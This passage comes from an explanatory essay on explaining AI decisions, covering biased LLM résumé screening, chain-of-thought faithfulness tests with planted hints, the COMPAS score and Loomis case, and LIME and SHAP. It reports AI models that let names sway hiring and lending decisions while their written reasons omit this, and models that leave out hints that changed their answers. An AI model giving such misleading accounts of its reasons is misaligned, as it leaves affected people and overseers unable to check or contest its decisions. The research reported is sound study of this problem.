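Suppose the average position is 4 for one group and 2 for the other, so b is 3. A résumé at 3.8 moves down by 0.8 and one at 2.1 moves up by 0.9, so both end at 3 and no longer differ along this direction. The researchers made the same edit for gender and applied both edits at every layer and token.

In the four models the researchers edited, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés that signalled race only through an alumni group. Without the edit, models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had not used colleges to find the direction, so the models were probably treating the college partly as a sign of race.

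The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In the realistic setting, it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted from 53.5 to 67.0 per cent and lowered Mistral Small's from 39.7 to 32.9 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but Gemma's rise of 13.5 points seems too large for that alone.

Editing requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers could edit only downloadable models. They had checked the written reasoning of commercial models, so no model went through both tests. In the commercial models, the matched résumés show that names and pronouns changed decisions even though the reasoning did not mention them. In the downloadable models, the edit ties the gap to an internal representation of race or gender rather than to some accidental feature of the names.

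### Later hiring tests

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used the same collection of résumés to test seven models, all of which wrote out their reasoning. They had another language model suggest attributes that might matter, produced pairs of résumés that differed in one attribute, and counted how often the decision flipped each way. Five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured Black applicants, by about 3 to 5 points, without citing gender or race as a reason. The standard for "without citing" is looser than the zero citations Karvonen and Marks reported, because it allows the reasoning to cite the attribute in up to 30 per cent of the flipped cases.

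They found similar behaviour in simulated lending. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others with the same finances, and cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where its decision flipped. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

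Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1, and openly guessed applicants' backgrounds from their names. Its reasoning is therefore more candid, but not necessarily a better account of what caused its decisions. In the loan task it would note an applicant's background and call it irrelevant, and many of the attributes that affected other models' decisions had no significant effect on Grok's. Whether a model mentions race therefore does not prove whether race affected its decision.

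The direction of the bias also varies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of fourteen models with tens of thousands of paired applications each, found that models favouring Black-sounding names tended to favour female ones too, but one model preferred White and male names. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by about 1 to 3 per cent. Part of that gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, it made up between a third and three fifths of the gap. So an applicant who knows only that a language model read the application cannot predict the direction of any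 bias, which may differ between an interview decision and a salary estimate.

### Planting a hint

Hiring experiments need many résumés to establish that a name made a difference. Researchers who study chains of thought in general often use a test in which they plant the cause themselves. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives a typical version. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without help. It then gets the same question with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If it switches to that option, the hint has presumably influenced it, and a judge, usually another language model, reads the chain of thought to see whether it acknowledges the hint. The result is a simple ratio:

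acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The approach goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions with the options reordered so that the right answer always had the same letter. The models often picked that letter for the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks. In their explanations, the models never mentioned the pattern and argued for whichever option they had chosen. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length before answering. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint, it acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39 per cent.

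Young's figures for 2026 are higher. Across twelve downloadable reasoning models, 69.7 per cent of 10,276 influenced answers came with an acknowledgement of the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It varied a good deal with the kind of hint, but model size was a poor predictor of it.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledgement rate |
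|---|---|
| The model had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages do not show that models became more candid between 2025 and 2026. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, almost double the earlier figure, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The judging method also matters, since a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

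For a job applicant, the more important comparison in Young's data is between the models' chains of thought and their final answers. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Nobody had asked the models to mention the hint in their answers, so leaving it out was not necessarily concealment. But a rejected applicant would normally receive something like the final answer, and an employer who passes on only that may be leaving out the more informative chain of thought.

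A hint that points to a particular option is also much blunter than a name on a résumé. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested subtler influences on fifteen downloadable models. They asked for help with contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included either a summary stating the user's preference or emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer it. When the answer followed the preference, all fifteen models were more likely to write that they were tailoring it if the preference had been stated than if it had to be inferred. Among the eleven models that also rated how clear each text was, a difference of 13 to 14 points remained after the researchers allowed for clarity. Race usually has to be inferred from a résumé, so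 if the pattern carries over to hiring, hint tests will overstate how often models disclose its influence.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted cues. One sign the paper used was a model giving the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and arguing for it differently each time.

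### When written reasons are informative

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count an incomplete explanation as a false one. Any short account of a network's computation must leave things out, and an account that omits the hint may still describe reasoning that contributed to the answer. In three small models, they replaced each chain of thought that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings more than a fifth of the answers changed, and in one setting 60 per cent did, so the text had influenced some of the answers.

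They also sampled many responses to each question. With sixteen attempts, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor's opinion at least once, which suggests that a single response often omits it for lack of room or by chance. The other two models stayed below 50 per cent, and extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or visual marks.

The distinction is sound, and it fits the case of Todd Baker. His name may have led the model to dwell on his weaknesses, which may then have led it to reject him. If so, the reasons it gave were real, but they left out the influence of his name. This would matter to a researcher studying the model, but it would not help Baker if he suspected discrimination, because he would need to know whether his name had played a part.

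A model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model cannot do the task without it. A model multiplying two long numbers may need to write down the partial products, and a mistake in one will then usually lead to a wrong answer. Barez and colleagues accept that the text can be part of the computation on hard problems, and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. Written reasoning seems less trustworthy when a model screens résumés. Karvonen and Marks point out that a model can easily produce a plausible justification for either decision, and in their yes-or-no condition models decided without writing any reasoning.

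Some evidence also suggests that models can report what drives their choices. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on thousands of choices made by invented characters, such as choices between flats that differed in five attributes, including size and ceiling height. Each character gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, which the training examples never stated. When the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, the answers correlated with the weights behind their actual choices at 0.54 and 0.50 respectively. The correlation was about zero for models without this training, so common sense could not explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75.

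The share of variation that the reports account for, which is the square of the correlation, rises here from less than a third to a little over half. That is well above chance but a weak basis for settling a dispute about one decision. The experiment also concerned preferences that nobody has a motive to disguise and that people do not treat as improper in their writing, so it provides little evidence about how accurately a model would report the influence of race.

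People misreport their reasons too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often unaware of what influenced a choice and offer a plausible account instead. A shopper may say they chose a product for its quality when something in the surroundings swayed them. Human hiring can also be biased. Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications to real employers, in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Probably few of those employers would have given the name as their reason.

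Barez and colleagues nevertheless defend a stricter standard for models. They argue that people who make important decisions can be questioned and their accounts checked against documents, while users often take a model's reasoning at face value. Researchers may also inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. A more practical difference is that an employer can rerun a model on the same résumé with a different name, as Karvonen and Marks did, but can't do the same with a recruiter, who will remember the first reading.

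### What a rejected applicant can conclude

An applicant who receives a model's reasons can check them against her résumé. If the model wrote that she has no degree but her résumé lists one, she has found an error and has good grounds to ask a person to review the application. She still cannot tell whether the error caused the rejection, because the model might have rejected her without it and given a different reason.

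Even when the model's reasons are factually correct, a rejected applicant cannot conclude from them that the weaknesses they list decided the outcome, that correcting those weaknesses would get her an interview next time, or that her race or gender played no part. Advice from the model, such as learning a newer programming language, may be sensible in general, but it is poor evidence that following it would change the model's decision.

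Suppose a model selects 44 of 100 applicants for interview under one set of names, and 34 under another set with identical résumés. These numbers are invented, but close to those for Claude 4 Sonnet. Of the 66 people rejected under the second set, at least 10 would have got an interview under a name from the first. All 66 receive similar paragraphs about experience and fit, and nothing in those paragraphs distinguishes the applicants who lost an interview because of their name from those who would have been rejected either way.

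To find out whether she is one of them, someone would have to resubmit her résumé under other names, several times each, since a single changed answer could be chance. Finding out whether the system favours one group in general would require doing the same with many résumés. An applicant could try this on a public chatbot, but the experiments with Meta's careers page show that the result can depend on the wording around the résumé, which normally only the employer and its supplier can see.

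## The COMPAS risk score and explanations made from outside

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Courts and parole boards across the United States have used it. Its maker, Northpointe (since renamed Equivant), keeps the calculation secret. A language model that rejects a job applicant will at least write down some reasons, but a COMPAS report gives a defendant only numbers from 1 to 10, so anyone outside the company has to infer the reasons from the scores.

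The secret model behind COMPAS may be simple. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) reports that Northpointe has described it as logistic regression, a weighted sum converted into a probability, on a small set of variables. If so, a court order to publish the weights would make clear most of how COMPAS works, which is not true of the lender's neural network.

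### A sentence that cited a secret score

The leading case on such scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that gave Loomis high COMPAS scores for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending. It included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine the severity of a sentence or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

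Loomis argued that the score had violated his right to due process because he could not check a secret calculation, the score described groups rather than him, and it took account of his sex. The court rejected all three arguments and upheld the sentence.

The court distinguished the inputs from the secret calculation. Loomis had a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, including 12 arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole, but he couldn't see how the software weighted the answers. The court thought it was enough that he could point out wrong answers, had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, and was free to argue that other information showed the scores to be wrong.

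The Wisconsin Supreme Court limited how judges may use COMPAS scores. A judge may consider a score as one factor when deciding whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison, whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, and what conditions to set for that supervision. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing a score must warn judges that the calculation is secret, that scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about whether the scores are fair to minority defendants. They must also warn that nobody has yet validated the score on Wisconsin's population and that Northpointe did not develop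 it for sentencing.

These limits are hard to apply. A judge who decides that an offender cannot live safely in the community has nearly decided to send him to prison, so the permitted use overlaps with the forbidden one. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that the sentencing judge had given the score "little or no weight". He had said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and that it had reinforced what he already saw in Loomis's history. According to Northpointe's guide, the score is based largely on criminal history. The judge may therefore have counted the same facts twice, and without knowing how the score weighted its inputs, neither he nor Loomis could tell.

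The state and Loomis disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. The state believed that the software compared each offender with others of the same sex, while Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor. The court approved the use of sex for the sake of accuracy without deciding which side was right. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", but it had refused Northpointe's offer to file a brief.

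Checking the inputs did not help Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner whose case appears in Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. A parole board turned him down after a miscalculated COMPAS score, and he noticed only afterwards that his form contained an error. It was the kind of mistake that the Wisconsin court expected defendants to look for, but without the formula he could not show that it had changed his score, and the decision stood.

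Such errors are probably common. The full COMPAS questionnaire yields 137 variables, though each score uses only some of them. If clerks enter 1 per cent of answers wrongly, about three in four completed questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

### Two reconstructions of the same score

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with court records. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, contains two findings about race that people often treat as one.

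COMPAS's errors differed between Black and white defendants. Of the defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Of those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had received a low score. Anyone can count such errors without knowing how COMPAS works. Northpointe replied with a different definition of fairness, and *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, also rejected the charge of bias.

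The other finding is an explanation of the score. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants to predict whether each had scored above "low", using race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge and later reoffending. This is a post-hoc explanation, in which a simpler model approximates the results of one that the reporters could not inspect. ProPublica concluded that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score.

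The published coefficients show that this number describes only one kind of defendant. The regression adds up a total, z, for each defendant and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later offence, z is −1.526, which gives 17.9 per cent. For a Black man with the same record, z is 0.477 higher, which gives 25.9 per cent, a relative increase of 45 per cent. For otherwise similar men with five prior offences, the probabilities are 45 per cent if they are white and 57 per cent if they are Black, a relative difference of only about 26 per cent.

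Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the formula itself. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score as a weighted sum:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

It does not give the weights, but outsiders can still test the formula. People with no earlier record, whose first arrest happened at their current age, should have the lowest possible score for that age. If the formula is right, those lowest scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against age.

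The researchers estimated that each additional year of age lowers the violence score by 0.205 up to about age 22, by 0.070 until about 35, by 0.040 until about 48 and by 0.025 after that. The curve for the general reoffending score bends less sharply. The researchers then subtracted the estimated effect of age from the general score and tested whether race helped to predict the remainder. With their most accurate method, the typical error was 0.520 points without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account, and that ProPublica had mistaken an effect of age for an effect of race. Black defendants in the data had a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants.

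Rudin and colleagues write that ProPublica's regression assumed a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published table sorts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). A weaker form of their objection still holds, because the regression treats a man of 26 and a man of 44 alike, while on the reconstructed curve age alone makes their general scores differ by about 0.74 points. If Black defendants are younger within each band, the coefficient for race will include some of the effect of age.

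The evidence that race hardly matters also has a gap. Accounting for a modest difference between groups barely reduces the average error, because scores vary so much within each group. As a rough calculation, suppose the defendants were half Black and half white, and race was unrelated to the other predictors. Accounting for a fixed difference of 0.24 points between the two groups would then reduce the error from 0.520 to 0.506. On the reconstructed curve, 0.24 points is about the effect of four years of age for a defendant under 33.

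Northpointe's response exposed another mistake by Rudin and colleagues. They had found surprisingly little connection between criminal history and COMPAS scores, and suspected that COMPAS might rely heavily on questions about work and money instead. Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they redid the analysis with arrests, they found a clearer connection. On age, Northpointe defended its formula as an informal description for practitioners, and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues replied, "It is an equation!" Northpointe's defence suggests that they were right about the curve.

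The reporters, the academics and the company's guide each described COMPAS wrongly or incompletely, and outsiders could check these accounts only against the finished scores. Individual scores are also hard to explain from outside. One man in the Broward data had 40 prior charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, but received the lowest possible score for violence. A clerk may have left out part of his record, but outsiders can't confirm that without the formula and the inputs.

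### How LIME and SHAP work

A company that explains its own model has an advantage over ProPublica, because it can run the model on as many invented cases as it likes. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known feature attribution methods, both do this.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). The name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Suppose the invented lender wants to explain Ruth's predicted repayment probability of 0.87. The program makes thousands of altered copies of her file, with more or fewer missed payments, higher or lower debts and so on, and runs the network on each. It gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the real file. Then it fits a simple weighted sum, g, that reproduces the network's answers, f, as well as possible:

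choose g to minimise Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z runs over the altered copies and π(z) measures how closely each resembles Ruth's file. A further penalty keeps g short, so that it mentions only a few inputs. The coefficients of g are the explanation. A large negative coefficient for missed payments means that, among files like Ruth's, more missed payments go with a lower predicted probability.

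Someone has to decide how to alter the file and what counts as close. On the reconstructed age curve for COMPAS, the choice of neighbourhood changes the slope, though each slope correctly summarises its own neighbourhood. For a defendant aged 20, a neighbourhood covering ages 18 to 21 gives a drop of 0.205 points per year. One extending to the mid-thirties gives a much gentler slope because it includes the flatter part of the curve.

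SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), borrows a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out the proceeds of a joint project. The features take the place of the partners. The program starts from a comparison case, such as a typical approved borrower, and replaces its values with the applicant's, one feature at a time. It records how much the output changes when each feature goes in. Because the change can depend on which features went in before, it averages over every possible order. The share of feature i is

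φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the comparison values. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The lender's forty inputs give about 1.1 trillion combinations, so software usually samples them or exploits the model's structure.

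Shapley proved that only this division satisfies four reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the whole difference between the applicant and the comparison case. Features that always have the same effect must get equal shares, and a feature that never changes anything must get zero. If a model is the sum of two others, each feature's share must be the sum of its shares in those two models. This proof is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but the conditions determine the division only after someone has chosen the comparison.

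An example is a model that refuses an applicant if she has both missed payments and high debt, and approves her otherwise. Its output is 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, and the applicant here has both conditions. Two features can be added in only two orders, so each feature's share is the average of two changes in the output. The table compares her first with a person who has neither condition, and then with a person who already has missed payments.

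| Values taken from the applicant | Compared with a person with neither condition | Compared with a person with missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments only | 0 | 0 |
| High debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of missed payments** | **0.5** | **0** |
| **Share of high debt** | **0.5** | **1** |

In the first comparison, whichever condition is added second causes the refusal. Each is added second in one of the two orders, so each gets half the blame. In the second comparison, the other person already has missed payments, so adding the applicant's missed payments changes nothing, and high debt gets all the blame. Both answers follow from the formula, and in both the shares add up to 1.

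The difference could be serious for an applicant contesting the refusal. Suppose the missed payments belong to another person with the same name, and the model would have approved her without them. The second explanation gives missed payments a share of zero, so she could easily think that correcting them would not change the decision. A counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision, could have shown her that removing them would have led to approval.

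### How far people can trust the results

Explanation methods often disagree about the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen this. The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, one of which came from COMPAS. The methods often differed on which features were most important, how those features ranked, and whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. In a further study, data scientists who saw conflicting explanations mostly chose between them by rules of thumb, such as preferring a method they already knew.

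Disagreement alone does not prove that any of the methods is wrong, since each may measure something slightly different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), proves a stronger result about methods, including SHAP, whose shares add up to the whole difference and which treat the sum of two models as Shapley required. If the model could be any member of a moderately varied class, such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some basic questions about its behaviour, including whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the output.

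An example with a single feature shows why. Two lenders' models both give a 0.60 probability of repayment at the comparison income of $20,000 and 0.80 at the applicant's income of $40,000, so the attribution to income is 0.20 in both. But at $45,000, the first model gives 0.85 and the second gives 0.75. A pay rise to that level would help the applicant with the first lender and hurt with the second, and the identical attributions don't show this difference.

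The theorem proves that such failures can happen but doesn't establish how often they do in ordinary use. It doesn't apply to LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to the whole difference. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what question to answer, then running the model on cases chosen to answer it. For the applicant, that means running the model on her file with an income of $45,000.

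Later work has added to the doubts. According to Méloux and colleagues (2025), feature attribution and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Afroogh and colleagues (2026) argue that explaining a black box with a second model is paradoxical. If the second model were completely faithful to the first and people could understand it, the first would no longer be a black box, so any explanation that leaves it a black box must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. The network that adds modulo 113 fits the argument quite well, since it stopped being a black box once researchers had found its formula. But the argument is less damaging if, as Jacovi and Goldberg accept, a partly faithful explanation can be useful when people know where it holds. Afroogh and colleagues also cite a review of 34 explanation systems from 2019 to 2021, most of which gave shallow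 explanations. Interactive explanations helped users most but were the least common type.

The person who chooses among these methods usually has a stake in the result. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative from adversarial situations. In a cooperative situation, such as engineers debugging their own model or building a skin cancer detection tool with doctors, everyone wants the most informative explanation they can get. In an adversarial one, a bank that refuses a loan expects the customer to use the explanation against it, so it has little reason to reveal a weakness. The bank also chooses the explanation method and its settings. Bordt and colleagues add that people can make explanations misleading on purpose.

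Their argument holds even if the bank is honest. In the example with two conditions, a bank could sincerely regard either comparison as natural, and would have no reason to look for the one that helps the applicant. An outside examiner would have trouble objecting, because both comparisons are calculated correctly. Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners should generally test the decisions directly, and that a society unwilling to leave a bank this much discretion should require an interpretable model. They base this on incentives and the ambiguity of the methods, not on evidence of abuse by banks.

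### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use models that need no separate explanation. Her argument depends largely on accuracy. In criminal justice, she and others have found that simple models do not predict much worse than complicated ones. If they did, a court might reasonably accept some opacity in exchange for fewer mistakes.

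The best-known example is a short set of rules that a machine-learning program called CORELS found in the Broward County data. As Rudin and colleagues give it, the model predicts that a defendant will be arrested again if any of these is true:

- he is a man aged 19 or 20
- the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences
- the defendant has more than three prior offences

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. These rules predict new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS does. Dressel and Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), also matched the accuracy of COMPAS with a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions. In her opinion in Loomis's case, Justice Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which four facts about a person were as predictive as COMPAS.

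Matching COMPAS's accuracy is not a high standard. In ProPublica's data, treating medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending is correct for 4,716 of 7,214 defendants, or 65 per cent. The short rules are also wrong roughly a third of the time, and Rudin and colleagues do not recommend that courts use them.

The rules do give people grounds to challenge a prediction. A reader can see that a 20-year-old man with a clean record counts as a likely reoffender while a woman of the same age and record does not, and can object to that. If a 40-year-old's file lists four prior offences and one belongs to somebody else, he can show that correcting the file changes the prediction, which Rodríguez could not do with COMPAS.

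A visible calculation also helps the judge. COMPAS scores for general and violent reoffending leave out the current charge, and one Broward defendant accused of kidnapping, with no earlier charges, received the lowest score. A judge who wants to adjust the score for the kidnapping charge or a new drug treatment programme does not know how many points age and past arrests have already contributed, and so cannot tell how much to adjust it. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, finds it ironic that the Loomis court accepted the score because judges were free to discount it, when a judge understands the secret calculation no better than the defence does.

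One reply to Rudin is that risk scores are an easy case. A defendant's age and number of arrests mean something on their own, but a single pixel or word means very little, so a points table for pixels would be useless. Large neural networks have greatly outperformed simple models on images and text. Rudin limits her strongest claim to data with meaningful features, and for images she points to networks that compare parts of a picture with examples people can inspect. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) proposes another compromise, in which a network first identifies recognisable facts and a simple model then decides from those facts alone. An employer could use a language model to extract years of experience from a résumé and a points table to choose whom to interview. Applicants could check the extracted facts and the points, but anything the facts left out could not count in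 their favour.

Another reply is that companies need secrecy because they invest in a model in order to sell it, and they cannot easily sell a formula that anyone can copy. Rudin and colleagues accept this reasoning in general but doubt that it justifies secrecy in criminal justice, where academics have produced equally accurate models at no cost to the courts. Northpointe has argued that the agencies that buy COMPAS already have full access to its variables and scoring. The person being scored does not have that access. By 2020 the company was trying to patent its model, which would let it publish the formula and still prevent competitors from selling it.

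Interpretable models can also be harder to build. Rudin acknowledges that they may take considerable computing power and expert knowledge, since a program has to search an enormous number of possible rule lists for a short one that predicts well. But they may be easier to use, because the short rules need three facts from a defendant's file, while the COMPAS questionnaire includes questions such as how hard the person finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

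Courts could also abandon risk scores and leave the decision to judges. Rudin and colleagues object that a judge's reasoning is also a black box, and often inconsistent. According to *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), risk assessments have reduced costs, racial disparities and imprisonment in some places. These benefits are a reason to keep some kind of risk score, but they don't justify keeping its workings secret.

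### Whether explanations improve officials' decisions

An official who receives a score has to recognise when it is wrong. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10 per cent of cases, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. A good explanation should help staff identify the cases in which they should disagree.

Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023), in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*, tested this with 559 people recruited online. They trained their own risk model on ProPublica's data, and each participant estimated the risk of reoffending for 30 real defendants. One group saw only the defendants' profiles, another also saw the model's score, and four more groups saw the score with an explanation, which was either SHAP attributions or counterfactual statements.

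Seeing the score made people's predictions more accurate. On a scale where 0 is the accuracy of people who didn't see the score and 1 is the model's own accuracy, people who saw the score without an explanation reached 0.56. Those who also saw the full list of SHAP attributions reached 0.54, and those given the other explanations reached between 0.38 and 0.47. None of the explanations led to significantly better predictions than the score alone, although participants rated most of them moderately useful or better.

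One type of explanation, a varied set of counterfactual statements, did improve people's predictions when the model was wrong. But it was also associated with the largest racial difference in how people adjusted the score. Participants in every group lowered the model's scores more for Black defendants than for white ones, by 0.15 points with the unexplained score and 0.59 points with the varied counterfactuals. Some participants wrote that they expected an algorithm to be racist and had corrected for it, which they could do without learning anything about this model.

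*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) looks more encouraging at first. In the study, 48 Americans without legal expertise granted or denied parole to invented candidates modelled on the COMPAS data. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI supposedly was. The researchers made up both the recommendations and the charts, and the recommendations were right exactly half the time.

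Overall accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent. Among the candidates participants denied parole, the share who had reoffended rose from 45 per cent without help to 53 per cent with recommendations and 63 per cent with the charts. The accuracy gap between Black and white candidates fell from 27 percentage points to 17 and then 11, and the gap between men and women fell similarly. Participants found the version with charts the hardest to use.

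The smaller gaps may have little to do with the charts. Each participant judged four Black and four white candidates without help, eight of each with recommendations, and sixteen of each with charts. Chance produces bigger gaps in smaller samples. Someone who was right 60 per cent of the time regardless of race would show an average gap of about 27 percentage points with four candidates of each race, 19 with eight and 14 with sixteen. These gaps are close to those Daish and colleagues measured. They report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of questions, but the arithmetic suggests that this difference alone could account for most of the improvement.

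Neither experiment tested judges or parole officers. An official with years of experience may notice a wrong score that a layperson would miss, or may trust the tool more after using it every day. The participants also did not conduct a hearing or have a lawyer pointing out mistakes in the file, so the experiments provide little evidence about what a defendant could achieve by presenting an explanation to a judge.

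## Medical AI: explanation compared with trial evidence

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors use such drugs because patients who take them do better, on average, than similar patients who don't. Several philosophers argue that hospitals should judge AI the same way, and that doctors may rely on a system that has done well in good trials even if nobody can explain its outputs.

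### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known case for this view in 2019. *The Allure of Simplicity* calls it a consistency argument because it applies the same standards of evidence to AI as to other medical interventions. London thinks critics of opaque AI overestimate how well doctors can explain their own decisions. *"Just" accuracy?* quotes his claim that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are commonplace in medicine.

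A convincing explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. It took clinical trials to show that the theory was wrong. London concludes that a tested result deserves more trust than a convincing explanation of why something should work. A hospital that chooses the less accurate of two diagnostic systems because its staff can follow the calculation may miss illnesses that the other would have detected.

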